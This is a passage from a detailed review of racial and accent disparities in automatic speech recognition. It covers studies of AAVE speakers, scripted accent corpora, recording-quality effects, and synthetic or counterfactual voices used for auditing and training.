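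So the recognisers had trouble with AAVE and not simply with Black speakers. The correlation can't show whether pronunciation or grammar caused the trouble, because dialect density adds the two together. Most of the features counted were pronunciation features. The average coded snippet had 47 words, with 3.5 pronunciation features and 0.5 grammar features.

### Vocabulary and perplexity

Koenecke and colleagues wanted to know whether the recognisers' language models or their acoustic models caused the gap. They could not inspect the commercial systems directly, so they looked for indirect evidence.

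The team first tested whether missing vocabulary explained the gap, since a system that can only output words from a fixed list will fail on any word outside it. They approximated each system's list by collecting every word that appeared in any of its transcripts. Google's list covered 98.7% of the words Black speakers said and 98.6% of the words white speakers said, and the figures for the other systems were similar. Missing vocabulary therefore explains almost none of the gap.

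Next they measured how predictable each group's wording was. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a language model is choosing among at each step. For a transcript of words $x_1$ to $x_N$ it is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=2}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gives to each word after the words before it. If every word had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50. Lower values mean more predictable text. The companies' language models were not available, so the team used three public ones and assumed that the commercial models behaved similarly.

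| Language model | Perplexity, Black speakers | Perplexity, white speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL | 115 | 153 |
| GPT | 52 | 68 |
| GPT-2 | 45 | 55 |

The Black speakers' words were easier for all three models to predict. Koenecke and colleagues think this is partly because a smaller vocabulary is easier to predict. The Black speakers used 5,651 different words and the white speakers used 6,280, although the Black speakers said slightly more words in total.

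The same models did much worse on some AAVE grammar. GPT-2's perplexity was 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". For "where they from" it was 570, compared with 20 when "are" was included. The difference was sometimes small. "We able to fight for the cause" scored 54, and the standard version scored 51.

### The 206 identical phrases

The last test was a same-sentence comparison. The team searched the interviews for phrases of at least five words that a Black speaker and a white speaker of the same gender and about the same age had both said. They found 206, each five to eight words long, such as "and then a lot of the" and "and my mother was a". The table gives the published error rates for each system. The gaps, the ratios and the bottom row are not in the paper and were calculated from its rounded figures.

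| System | WER, Black speakers | WER, white speakers | Absolute gap (points) | WER ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 28% | 12% | 16 | 2.33 |
| IBM | 21% | 10% | 11 | 2.10 |
| Amazon | 18% | 8% | 10 | 2.25 |
| Google | 17% | 11% | 6 | 1.55 |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 6 | 1.86 |
| Average | 19.4% | 9.6% | 9.8 | 2.02 |

Koenecke and colleagues write in their abstract that the gap was "equally large" on identical phrases. That is true of the ratio, which was 1.84 on the speakers' own words and is 2.02 on the identical phrases, but the absolute gap falls from 16 points to about 9.8. Rounding could change the 9.8 by at most one point, so it can't explain the fall. For the two systems with published figures for both comparisons, the absolute gap also falls, from 22 points to 16 for Apple and from 12 to 6 for Microsoft, while both ratios rise.

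The phrases consist of very common words, as phrases shared by two strangers usually do, and they were easier for both groups. The white speakers' error rate halved as well. Pronunciation may roughly double the number of errors whatever the words are. If so, easier words would shrink the gap in points without changing the ratio, and wording would contribute little to the gap. But the figures would also fit if dialect wording adds several points to the gap that these phrases leave out. The 9.8 points are not the pronunciation part of the original 16, because the decomposition described earlier averages over one group's own sentences, and these phrases are easier than either group's sentences.

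The sample is also small. At eight words each, 206 phrases would come to 1,648 words, less than 2% of the number the Black speakers said in the main comparison.

The average error rates of 35% and 19% come from people saying different things, in 2,141 pairs of snippets matched on age, gender and length. Some accounts of the study confuse this comparison with the one in which speakers said the same words. Stanford News, in *Stanford researchers find that automated speech recognition is more likely to misinterpret black speakers*, reported that error rates were almost twice as high even when people "spoke the same words", and gave the 35% and 19% averages in the next sentence. Mojarad and Tang describe the study as having more than 2,000 matched utterances with identical wording.

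### The case against the acoustic models

Koenecke and colleagues conclude that the disparities come mainly from the acoustic models, and that the likely cause is too little training audio from Black speakers. They argue this partly by elimination. As Wassink (2021) summarised it in a talk titled *Uneven success*, the language models showed no bias, so the results "must be due" to phonetic factors. The comparison of identical phrases provides direct evidence.

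That evidence establishes that sound matters, but it can't rule out an effect of grammar, because the method of finding phrases excludes most dialect grammar. For example, "He a pastor" could be included only if a white Californian had also said it.

The perplexity test has a different weakness. It averages over many ordinary words, which hides a few very surprising ones. If one word in a 47-word snippet with a perplexity of 45, the GPT-2 figure for Black speakers, became a hundred times less probable, the perplexity would rise only to about 50, still below the white speakers' 55. Yet the recogniser could well get that word wrong. The error depends on whether a rival transcription such as "he's a pastor" is much more probable than what the person said, and for several AAVE phrases it was.

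Even so, the counts of dialect features suggest that Koenecke and colleagues were right about the average. A gap of 16 points means about 7.5 extra errors in a 47-word snippet. Snippets average half a grammatical feature each, so each feature would have to cause about 15 errors to produce the whole gap, far more than a missing "is" plausibly could. This rough estimate leaves out differences in vocabulary and topic, but grammatical features this rare can't be the main reason for a gap this large.

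### Region and recording equipment

All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so part of the gap could reflect region. Comparing identical phrases doesn't remove this problem, because the phrases come from the same interviews. Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge this, but they note that error rates rose with dialect density, which suggests that AAVE itself contributes to the gap. They also note that Sacramento and Humboldt County had similar error rates, although one is a state capital and the other is rural.

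The second reply is weak, since comparing two places in one state gives little evidence about differences between California and North Carolina. Chang and colleagues provide better evidence by comparing Black speakers from the same three CORAAL sites with young white speakers from six dialect regions across the country. Averaged over four recognisers, the WER was 12.5 points higher for the Black speakers, while the largest difference between regions was 7 points among the white speakers and 6.2 among the Black speakers. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also found a gap within a single region, though with only four speakers per group.

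Differences in recording equipment are harder to dismiss. The Princeville interviews were recorded on cassette in 2004, while all the others were recorded digitally at least a decade later. Koenecke and colleagues reply that dialect researchers often have to combine recordings of different ages and kinds. They also say that they excluded interviews with poor audio and that the differences were unlikely to affect their main results. But Princeville had both the highest dialect density and the highest error rate, so their evidence about density depends partly on the site with the worst recordings.

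*Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (Li, Cohen and Pakhomov, 2024) compares the CORAAL interviews from Princeville with a documentary, filmed with professional equipment, in which residents of the town talk about everyday topics. A large version of Whisper got 56% of the words wrong on the interviews and 29% on 316 utterances from the film. Li and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to recording quality. Some of it may have other causes, because the wording differed, people may speak more carefully to a film crew, and editors tend to keep the clearest takes.

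But cassettes can't explain the whole racial gap, because the Washington interviews were digital and their median WER of 31% was still 13 points above Sacramento's. The comparison by Chang and colleagues doesn't settle the question about equipment either, because their white speakers sat in a sound-treated booth. Those recordings scored 3.00 on an automatic measure of audio quality that runs from 1 to 5, while the CORAAL ones scored 2.29. Their study is therefore stronger evidence against the objection about region than against the one about equipment.

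### Habitual "be" and other features

A comparison within one group avoids many of these problems. *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Martin and Tang, 2020) studied the habitual "be" of AAVE, which marks something that happens regularly. "I be in my office by 7:30" means the speaker is usually there by then. This "be" sounds the same as the one in "I'll be in my office", so a recogniser that treats the two differently is probably responding to the surrounding words.

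Martin and Tang took every "be" that Black speakers said in more than 100 hours of CORAAL interviews and sorted them by hand into 376 habitual uses and 2,974 others. They ran the recordings through Google's commercial system and the open-source DeepSpeech. They counted a "be" as correct only if the output kept its grammatical role. Transcribing "I be in my office by 7:30" as "I'll be in my office by 7:30" was an error, because it turns a habit into a plan. Under WER, that is one wrong word in seven.

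| Result when each system heard one utterance at a time | Habitual "be" | Other "be" |
|---|---|---|
| Google: "be" correct | 32.7% | 71.6% |
| DeepSpeech: "be" correct | 8.0% | 39.2% |
| Google: WER of words before / after "be" | 55% / 48% | 37% / 35% |
| DeepSpeech: WER of words before / after "be" | 73% / 68% | 60% / 56% |

When Google's system was given the speaker's whole turn, its accuracy on habitual "be" fell to 28.5%, while its accuracy on other uses rose to 76.9%. The difference between habitual and other uses remained after Martin and Tang adjusted for background noise, speaking rate, errors on nearby words and the amount of context, and allowed for differences between speakers.

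The effect on neighbouring words was less consistent. When the analysis controlled for whether "be" itself was correct, Google still made more errors around habitual "be" when given single utterances, but not when given whole turns. DeepSpeech made more errors only on the words that followed. Controlling for errors on "be" may hide part of the harm, because those errors can cause errors on the words next to it.

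These results don't contradict the conclusion about acoustic models. A construction that appears 376 times in 100 hours has little effect on an average, but the software usually gets it wrong when someone uses it. Martin and Tang therefore argue that WER is a poor measure of the harm, because it gives every word equal weight.

Later work has tried to trace errors to particular features of pronunciation. Wassink, Gansen and Bartholomew (2022), in *Uneven success*, coded 18 such features in recordings of speakers from four ethnic groups, transcribed with Microsoft's recogniser. The features accounted for 20% of its errors, a substantial share for a short list. Some of the other errors had little to do with dialect. In an earlier talk on the same project, Wassink reported that place names and other proper names made up 12% of the errors for African American speakers.

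Chang and colleagues examined the most common mistakes their four recognisers made on CORAAL. Many were near-phonetic spellings that matched the sound but not the standard spelling, such as "an" for "and" (207 times) and "dat" for "that" (69 times). Other mistakes changed the grammar. The recognisers added an "-s" ending 1,268 times to the Black speakers' words and 711 times to the white speakers', which fits with AAVE speakers often leaving that ending off.

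How often a feature occurs matters as much as how many errors it causes each time. Mojarad and Tang, whose estimates appear above, point out that shortened consonant clusters are very common and that a missing "is" or "are" is less so. A small effect on many words can add up to more errors than a large effect on a few sentences. They also found no sign that the two features increased each other's effect when they occurred together. But their models do not adjust for interview site, so some of the large effect of the missing verb may come from older or poorer recordings.

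### One network instead of two models

Attributing errors to the acoustic model identifies a part to retrain only if the recogniser has a separate acoustic model. In a single-network system, the same finding shows only that certain pronunciations raise the error rate even when the words stay the same.

Chang and colleagues left out a separate language model to study the audio side alone, but they acknowledge that the network still has an internal one. Mojarad and Tang cite an experiment in which three recent recognisers beat human listeners on coherent sentences but only about matched them when the words were scrambled. The systems' advantage seems to have come from predicting words rather than from recognising sounds better.

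Predicting words from context can make a system better at transcribing AAVE pronunciation but worse at transcribing AAVE grammar. If someone says "tes'" in an otherwise ordinary sentence, the context makes "test" the likely word. If someone says "she happy", prediction favours "she's happy", which is wrong. Mojarad and Tang's results fit this account. In a Kaldi system, which has separate acoustic and language models, the odds of transcribing a word exactly were 2.16 times as high when the speaker pronounced the whole consonant cluster. In the small Whisper model, they were only 1.23 times as high. Yet Whisper had the largest penalty for a missing "is" or "are" relative to its average error rate, at about 40% of that average. The two systems also differ in training data, so their designs may not explain these differences.

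Koenecke and colleagues recommended collecting more speech from AAVE speakers, and that advice applies to single networks too. For these networks, the transcripts matter as much as the audio, because the network learns its wording from them. If transcribers change "he a pastor" to "he's a pastor", the network will learn to make the same change.

Waiting for larger models is less promising. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of English recordings. The gap between standard accents and the worst-served accent shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight. The recordings cover mostly second-language and regional accents, not AAVE, but the voice-command results from Ginjala and colleagues raise a similar concern for Black Americans. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had far lower error rates than any system in the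 2020 study, but a higher ratio between the error rates for Black and white speakers. The ratios aren't directly comparable, because the 2020 study used interviews rather than commands.

Mojarad and Tang suggest separating sound from expectation more directly by running the same recogniser with and without an added language model. If expectations about standard English cause the rewriting, the version with the added model should change "she happy" to "she's happy" more often. The reference transcripts would have to accept both "tes'" and "test", so that a faithful spelling of someone's speech no longer counts as an error.

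## Audits in which every speaker says the same text

Interviews with different people share only short, ordinary phrases, so an auditor who wants plenty of identical wording has to write a script and ask people to read it. Several public collections of English speech were recorded this way, and they provide much of the evidence on how recognisers handle foreign accents.

### Passages, sentence lists and scripted answers

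Every speaker in the Speech Accent Archive, a collection at George Mason University, reads the same 69 words, which begin "Please call Stella" and continue with a shopping list that includes snow peas, blue cheese and a toy frog. According to Metzger and colleagues, speakers get one minute to look over the passage and ask about unfamiliar words before they record it. The archive holds 3,038 recordings by speakers of 392 native languages. Because the passage is so short, one wrong word adds 1.4 percentage points to a speaker's WER.

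Sentence lists yield more speech from fewer people. L2-ARCTIC contains about an hour of read English from each of 24 non-native speakers, two men and two women for each of six native languages (Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin, Spanish and Vietnamese). The sentences come from out-of-copyright books on Project Gutenberg. ALLSSTAR has 102 non-native and 26 native speakers, all students at Northwestern University. Each read 120 short sentences and three longer texts, including extracts from *The Little Prince* and the Declaration of Human Rights. Many of the short sentences are plain ones from a hearing test, such as "the salt shaker is empty".

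Al-Ali, Marew and colleagues (2026) describe the newest of these corpora in *CARB*. They wrote 2,244 question-and-answer pairs, such as "Where does an ocean fish live?" with the answer "In the ocean", and paid 138 people from 54 countries to read answers aloud. Some answers are deliberately wrong but sound similar to the right one, such as "In the motion". The speakers recorded themselves wherever they happened to be, because the team wanted ordinary recording conditions. Reviewers checked a trial batch and then the full set from each speaker, and asked for a new recording when someone had clearly skipped or replaced words. They never rejected a recording because of an accent, even when the accent changed the meaning.

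### Short answers in CARB

The test part of CARB has 222 items. Its readers are 88 people who appear nowhere else in the corpus and ten who recorded every answer. Al-Ali and colleagues ran eight recognisers on it. The best, a model from NVIDIA's Parakeet family, had a WER of 12.4%, and the largest Whisper model had 12.7%.

Three English tutors from Canada, the US and the UK grouped the speakers by listening to several recordings from each and rating the accent as native, light, medium or heavy. WER rose with accent strength. On the same answers, it was 1.4 to 2.3 times as high for heavy accents as for native ones, depending on the recogniser.

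That ratio depends on the tutors' accent ratings, and their agreement ranged from fair to substantial on a scale that corrects for chance. A tutor may call an accent heavy partly because the words are hard to make out, so some of the link between accent and errors may come from how the groups were defined. Grouping speakers by the language family of their first language avoids this, and large differences remain. Speakers of Japanese, Sino-Tibetan and Niger-Congo languages had the highest error rates in every system, while native English speakers and speakers of Austronesian languages had consistently lower ones.

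The length of the answer mattered more than the accent.

| Type of answer | Items in the test part | WER, best to worst recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | 125 | 34–68% |
| Phrase | 21 | 10–32% |
| Sentence | 58 | 7–24% |

The other 18 answers are numbers. When an answer is a single word, the recogniser has no neighbouring words to help it choose between, for example, "species" and "spices". The script is also harder than usual because Al-Ali and colleagues took many items from answers that recognisers had got wrong in educational software. One item, "The gail is leaping", was originally a wrong transcript of "The girl is sleeping". CARB is therefore good at exposing weaknesses, but its error rates don't show how often a voice assistant fails.

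The team also added the recording of the question to the start of each answer, transcribed the combined audio and kept only the words of the answer. WER generally fell by 2 to 8%, with the largest drops for single words and for medium and heavy accents. The gap between accents therefore depends on what comes before the sentence as well as on the sentence itself. However, when the speaker gave a wrong answer, every system became more likely to transcribe the right one instead.

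For 402 of the recordings, the tutors also judged whether the pronunciation was acceptable. Whisper did best, with errors in about 40% of the accented answers they accepted. NVIDIA's models made errors in 48 to 68%, and two older models in 71 to 80%. Al-Ali and colleagues conclude that the bias "stems purely from the effect of accent". Their evidence is too thin to support that conclusion, because all 402 recordings come from two speakers and the three tutors disagreed on about a third of them. More than half the test items are also single words, on which every system had a WER of at least 34% across all speakers, including native ones. The systems might therefore have made errors in a large share of native speakers' answers to the same list too. Errors in 40% of accepted answers would be a problem for a language-learning app whatever their cause, because the app would mark learners wrong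 for answers that a teacher would accept.

### Gaps across 16 systems

For the comparison of 16 recognisers mentioned earlier, Metzger and colleagues used four older corpora: the three described above and OpenSLR83, a collection of read speech from Britain and Ireland. They divided these into eight test sets. In each set, they subtracted the WER of a standard accent, either mainstream US or southern British English, from that of the accent with the highest average WER.

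The average gap across the 16 systems ranged from 9 points between Irish and southern British speakers in OpenSLR83 to 26 points between Vietnamese-accented and mainstream US speakers reading *The Little Prince*.

Choosing the worst-recognized accent in each set makes these figures larger than they would be in a plain comparison of native with non-native speakers. It also makes them less stable, because ALLSSTAR has only about five speakers per native language, and one or two people with poor recordings could decide which language comes last. The Irish figure also mixes the effects of accent and gender, because all the Irish speakers in OpenSLR83 are men, while half the southern British recordings in the sample are by women.

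A fixed corpus is well suited to comparing successive systems because the speakers, words and microphones stay the same. Whisper's first large version, from 2022, correctly transcribed "the salt shaker is empty" from a speaker of Nkore, a Ugandan language, but NVIDIA's Canary, released in 2025, produced "the sword sheikah is empty". In the worst case, the WER for Nkore speakers on one list of hearing-test sentences was 65 percentage points higher with Meta's MMS, from 2023, than with the Whisper version released five months earlier. Increases in WER between systems were much smaller for mainstream US speakers.

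The developers of these systems may not have noticed. In the technical reports, Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations on English test sets, 12 of which used a set designed with accents in mind.

On the scripted sentences of L2-ARCTIC, even the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English had a gap of 10 points. On unscripted speech, Metzger and colleagues report gaps of about 20 points for some of the latest systems. The unscripted baseline is too weak to show that reading from a script halves the measured gap. In the unscripted part of L2-ARCTIC, 22 of the speakers describe a series of pictures about a mix-up with suitcases. The corpus has no native speakers doing the same task, so one of the researchers recorded a single description to represent all native speakers of American English.

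One person's recording may be unusually clear or noisy, and a speech researcher who knows the purpose of the test is not a typical speaker. The accent recognised least accurately also changed between the two sets, from Vietnamese to Korean. The 20-point gap is good evidence that recognisers have serious trouble with some non-native speakers' unscripted English, but it is unknown how much larger the gap is than on scripted English.

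### How the gap changes with the corpus

*Scaling Conformation Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Roll and Graham, 2025) compares native and non-native speakers using ten recognisers and seven corpora. The Speech Accent Archive gives the cleanest comparison because all its speakers read the same passage. The gaps and ratios in this table come from the published, rounded error rates.

| System | WER, native | WER, non-native | Absolute gap (points) | WER ratio |
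|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 3.6% | 11.9% | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Whisper medium | 1.0% | 4.6% | 3.6 | 4.6 |
| Whisper large | 0.9% | 4.2% | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Canary-1B | 0.8% | 4.0% | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Phi-4 | 1.1% | 5.0% | 3.9 | 4.5 |

The large Whisper model gets less than one of the 69 words wrong on average for a native speaker and about three for a non-native speaker. These gaps are much smaller than those Metzger and colleagues found, mainly because Roll and Graham average over all non-native accents instead of choosing the worst.

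Results are similar for L2-ARCTIC when the native baseline is CMU ARCTIC, an earlier set of recordings that supplied its sentences. Canary-1B had a WER of 2.4% on CMU ARCTIC and 7.1% on L2-ARCTIC. However, different teams made the two sets of recordings, so the equipment may not be comparable even though the wording is.

Roll and Graham's main claim is that better recognisers have larger relative gaps. They report that the non-native WER exceeded the native one by 244% for Whisper tiny and by 504% for Whisper medium. These percentages pool several corpora, and the non-native data include two collections of language learners, one from formal speaking tests and one from an online practice site. No native speakers did the same tasks. The learners' error rates were far higher than those on the archive passage (for Whisper medium, 20.7% on the speaking tests against 4.6% on the passage). On the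 archive passage alone, the excess still grows, but only from about 230% for Whisper tiny to 360% for Whisper medium, so the pooled figures exaggerate the trend.

In Common Voice, a crowdsourced corpus whose volunteers record sentences on their own devices, Roll and Graham found almost no difference between native and non-native speakers for most of the models they tested. They suggest that varied recording conditions mask the usual gap. That explanation seems incomplete, since poor microphones should add errors for both groups. People who volunteer to read English sentences online may also speak English better than most learners, and volunteers label their own accents, so some labels may be wrong. The same recogniser can have nearly equal error rates for both groups on one corpus and an error rate several times higher for non-native speakers on another.

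Roll and Graham also found that Canary-1B had a WER of about 10% for speakers of tonal languages, such as Mandarin and Vietnamese, compared with about 5.5% for speakers of languages with word stress. CARB's results partly fit this pattern, since its hardest groups include the Sino-Tibetan and Niger-Congo families, many of whose languages are tonal. But they also include Japanese, which is not tonal in this sense, so tone can't be the whole explanation.

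### Reading aloud and misreading

Linguists who record the same people reading and chatting usually hear more standard pronunciation in the reading. A same-sentence test therefore probably makes speakers of a regional or ethnic dialect sound more like other speakers than they do in daily life.

Recognisers make fewer errors on read speech than on conversation. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven systems on both kinds of speech in four languages. The average WER in English was 4.1% on read sentences and 19.9% on conversations. The speakers and topics also differed, so speaking style doesn't explain all of that difference, and the averages are not split by speaker group. A better test would record the same native and non-native speakers in both styles. ALLSSTAR contains suitable recordings, because its speakers also described pictures and answered questions, but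 Metzger and colleagues analysed only the readings.

Reading aloud can also widen the error gap for language learners, because a script may contain words they would never choose and don't know how to pronounce. For example, "five thick slabs of blue cheese" has several sounds and consonant clusters that many languages lack, but a learner ordering food could just ask for cheese.

Learners also misread the text, and if the script is the reference transcript, each misread word can count as a recogniser error. Suppose the text has "six spoons of fresh snow peas" and the speaker says "six spoon of fresh snow pea". A recogniser that transcribes the speech exactly makes two errors in six words, a WER of 33%, while one that adds the missing endings has a WER of zero. If non-native speakers misread one more word in every hundred than native speakers do, that could add about one percentage point to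 the gap, almost a third of the 3.3 points for the large Whisper model on the archive passage.

Checking the recordings helps find obvious departures from the script. The CARB reviewers caught skipped and replaced words. Metzger and colleagues discarded ALLSSTAR recordings on which every recogniser had a WER above 100%, reasoning that the speaker must have read something else. This filter catches a recording filed under the wrong sentence, but not a missing word or a changed ending.

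Some misreadings are also impossible to tell from accents. A speaker who drops the "s" from "spoons" may have misread the word, or may have a first language in which words don't end that way. In CARB, one tutor thought a Japanese speaker's "ocean" needed correction, and the other two thought it was fine. An auditor can have people transcribe what they hear and use that as the reference instead of the script, but the result then depends on how familiar the transcribers are with the accent.

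### Familiar texts and unequal microphones

The Stella passage has been public for many years and may well be in recognisers' training data. A system that has learned the passage can predict "snow peas" after "six spoons of fresh" even if the speaker's pronunciation is hard to follow. This would help most with strong accents, where the sound is least informative, and so make the error gap look smaller than it would on new text.

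There is no direct proof that this happens. Native speakers' very low error rates, around 1% with most of the systems that Roll and Graham tested, fit the idea, but clear recordings of simple words would also produce them. *The Little Prince* is a partial counterexample, since it is a famous book and produced the largest average gap in the tests by Metzger and colleagues. Auditors could settle the question for a given system by having the same people read the Stella passage and a new one with similar sounds and vocabulary. Writing new items, as the CARB team did, avoids the problem only until developers train on the published corpus.

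Differences in microphones and rooms are a more certain problem. Many researchers contributed recordings to the Speech Accent Archive. Its protocol covers background noise and distance from the microphone, but Metzger and colleagues note that quality and procedure still vary. CARB's speakers used whatever equipment they had, and that equipment could differ systematically between countries.

Tay and colleagues measured how much recording quality can matter by degrading existing recordings in controlled ways, keeping the speaker and the words the same.

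| Condition | Average WER on read English |
|---|---|
| Original recording | 4.1% |
| Echoing room | 9.5% |
| Landline telephone | 10.4% |
| Distortion from excessive volume | 15.6% |
| Microphone 4 to 16 metres away | 15.8% |

Most of these conditions are harsher than would be allowed in a careful corpus, but milder differences also matter. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) took sentences in a computer-generated Turkish voice and gave each one the background noise, frequency balance, loudness and compression of a volunteer's real recording. This raised average WER across six recognisers by 3.9 points. That increase is larger than the gap between native and non-native speakers for the large Whisper model on the Stella passage, although the languages and systems differ.

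Some auditors avoid the problem by recording everyone under the same conditions. Herron and colleagues recommend equal recording quality across groups but add that, in practice, some groups use older equipment in noisier places.

### Synthetic and converted voices

Text-to-speech software can keep more conditions constant than any group of human readers, because it produces the same sentence in many voices without a microphone or room and never skips a word. Herron and colleagues see this as a way to get two utterances that differ only in the characteristic under study, which no set of real speakers can provide.

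*When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) describes a large set of same-sentence recordings for auditing models that interpret audio. Each of 24 voices (two genders, three age bands and four accents) reads the same 120 sentences in ten styles, such as cheerful or whispered. A Google text-to-speech system produced all 28,800 recordings. Human checkers listened to 8% of them and largely agreed about the gender, age and accent they heard. The paper lists as limitations that these are perceived attributes of a voice, not real demographic groups, and that all the recordings came from one synthesiser.

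The quality check on the recordings would be another problem for anyone who reused the grid to audit speech recognition. The team ran every recording through a recogniser and regenerated it if more than 5% of the words came out wrong. This affected only 3.1% of the recordings, but those are the ones in which a recogniser might have trouble with an accent.

Researchers have used converted voices more for training than for auditing. Sarı (2021), in *Learning Speech Embeddings for Speaker Adaptation and Speech Understanding*, applied the counterfactual training mentioned earlier. Each recording had a "counterfactual twin" with the same words but a different speaker gender, age or education level. To make the twins, a neural network learned to compress a recording together with a label for the speaker's group and then rebuild it. Switching the label before rebuilding produced the twin.

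The recogniser then learned from a combined loss, a number that training tries to make small. In simplified notation, with $x$ for the original recording, $x'$ for its twin and $P_t(k)$ for the probability the recogniser gives to character $k$ at time $t$, the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{transcript}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{t,k} \big[\log P_t(k \mid x') - \log P_t(k \mid x)\big]^2$$

The first term penalises wrong transcripts of the original, and the second penalises any difference between the outputs for the two versions. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts.

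Sarı tested the method on CORAAL, the interviews with Black Americans described earlier. Errors were measured by character error rate (CER), which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words. The table shows results for twins with a different age or education level.

| Training | Average CER | CER, men | CER, women | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 38.0% | 44.0% | 32.6% | 11.4 |
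| Age changed, λ = 200 | 36.2% | 41.6% | 31.2% | 10.4 |
| Education changed, λ = 200 | 37.5% | 42.4% | 33.3% | 9.1 |
| Education changed, λ = 300 | 53.6% | 56.7% | 50.9% | 5.8 |
| Age changed, λ = 1,000 | 86.7% | 86.8% | 87.0% | −0.2 |

With a moderate weight on equality, the method slightly reduced both the errors and the gap. On LibriSpeech, a corpus of audiobook readings, changing the gender label cut the gap between women and men from 1.7 points to 1.4. *Counterfactually Fair Automatic Speech Recognition* (Sari, Hasegawa-Johnson and Yoo, 2021), the journal version of the work, also reports lower average error and smaller gaps. With too much weight on equality, the recogniser performs similarly for men and women because it fails for nearly everyone. The CORAAL test set has only 14 men and 6 women, so a few individuals could account for the smaller changes in the table.

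Sarı also compared the ordinary recogniser's errors on real recordings with its errors on their gender-changed twins. The error rates differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, although those for men and women in the same corpus differed by 11.4 points. An auditor with only the twins would have concluded that gender made no difference.

This has two plausible explanations. The conversion may have changed too little, since Sarı's example shows little change beyond energy moving between nearby frequencies. Or the real gap may have little to do with how men's and women's voices sound. Sarı points out that the men in the test set had less education on average and may have used more AAVE, and that the training data contained more speech by women. In either case, the twins left out whatever caused most of the gap.

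Accents are also a difficulty for voice conversion because ordinary software changes the voice but keeps the accent of the original recording, as Lin and colleagues explain. When researchers converted non-native Dutch speech to new voices, they got more voices with the same accent but no native counterparts to compare them with.

### Whether a synthetic accent can replace a real one

The most direct way to check synthetic voices is to run a recogniser on real and synthetic versions of the same text. Tay and colleagues did this for English-speaking children. The largest Whisper model had a WER of 21.7% on the real recordings and 3.7% on synthetic child voices reading the same transcripts, so an audit using only the synthetic voices would have greatly underestimated the error rate for real children. The synthetic voices had a childlike pitch but lacked the hesitations and unsteady articulation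 of real children.

Synthetic speech can also produce a higher WER than real speech. *A Text-to-Speech Pipeline, Evaluation Methodology, and Initial Fine-Tuning Results* (2022) reports a WER of 25.6% on synthetic child speech and 15.3% on real child speech, using an older synthesiser and a recogniser trained on adult speech. For accented English, *Scalable Controllable Accented TTS* (2025) reports that Whisper had a WER of 7.1% on real recordings and 7.1% to 23.2% on synthetic ones, depending on the synthesiser. An auditor could therefore find a large gap or none by choosing a different synthesiser.

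Even the matching figure of 7.1% does not guarantee that the synthesiser has reproduced the accent faithfully. The paper uses word error rate (WER) to check that a synthesiser has kept the words intact, so a lower figure counts as better. Developers who choose a synthesiser by this measure will tend to favour voices that recognisers already transcribe accurately.

Human judges don't solve this, because they have their own biases. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), listeners rated Japanese-accented English as less natural than American English, and rated it lower still when the speaker was less proficient. Native English listeners marked down strong accents more than Japanese listeners did, even when listeners were told to judge only how human the voice sounded. A team that discards voices rated as unnatural may therefore discard the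 strongest accents.

The range of synthetic voices for sale is also narrow. *It's not a representation of me* (2025) asked 307 people to judge commercial synthetic voices in their own accent. In May 2024, ElevenLabs, one of the two companies in the study, offered five English accents, and its only "African" voices were Nigerian.

Still, synthetic accents carry some information about real ones. Herron and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which artificial voices reproduced the patterns of errors that recognisers make on non-native speech. Training results also support this. *Improving Accented Speech Recognition using Data Augmentation based on Unsupervised Text-to-Speech Synthesis* (2024) reports that adding 250 hours of synthetic unaccented speech to the training data cut errors on real accented speech by a relative 4% or so, and that synthetic accented speech cut them further. In *Synthetic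 Cross-accent Data Augmentation for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2023), Lin and colleagues tried a similar approach with seven accents, tested it partly on L2-ARCTIC, and saw only a limited benefit. However, synthetic speech can be useful for training without being accurate enough for measurement.

Tuncer and colleagues put a number on that accuracy. They define the worth of a synthetic test set $S$ as the number $n$ of randomly chosen real recordings that would estimate the real WER equally well:

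$$E\,|\hat{W}(n) - W| = |W(S) - W|$$

Here $W$ is a recogniser's WER on all the real recordings, $\hat{W}(n)$ is its WER on $n$ of them, and $W(S)$ is its WER on the synthetic set. Synthetic versions of 507 Turkish recordings were made, changing one thing at a time. With a standard voice from the XTTS synthesiser, the 507 synthetic recordings were worth 9 real ones. The best version used a different synthesiser, cloned each speaker's voice, and added the noise and sound quality of the original recording. It was worth 122 real recordings when tested with six recognisers (95% interval 49 to 239) and 70 when tested with nineteen.

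Cloning the speaker made the synthetic set better at showing which sentences are hard to recognise, but the set did not reliably predict the error rate on real speech. With the Chatterbox synthesiser, cloning raised the rank correlation between errors on the real and synthetic versions of each sentence from 0.41 to 0.55. Clones from a third synthesiser, VoxCPM2, reached a correlation of 0.62, but WER was 10.2 points lower on the clones than on the real speakers, so the set was only as useful as 3 real recordings.

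Synthetic voices did better at ranking systems. All the Chatterbox versions of the Turkish sentences put the six recognisers in the same order as the real recordings did. A developer could use such voices to choose between two systems or to find sentences worth recording with real people. Measuring a gap between groups is harder because the synthetic speech has to be equally realistic for both. If cloning lowers the error rate by 2 points for native speakers and 10 points for non-native speakers, the measured gap is 8 points too small. Tuncer and colleagues pooled all their speakers, so their results can't rule this out. An auditor would need real recordings from each group to check.

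## Audits that compare groups on different recordings

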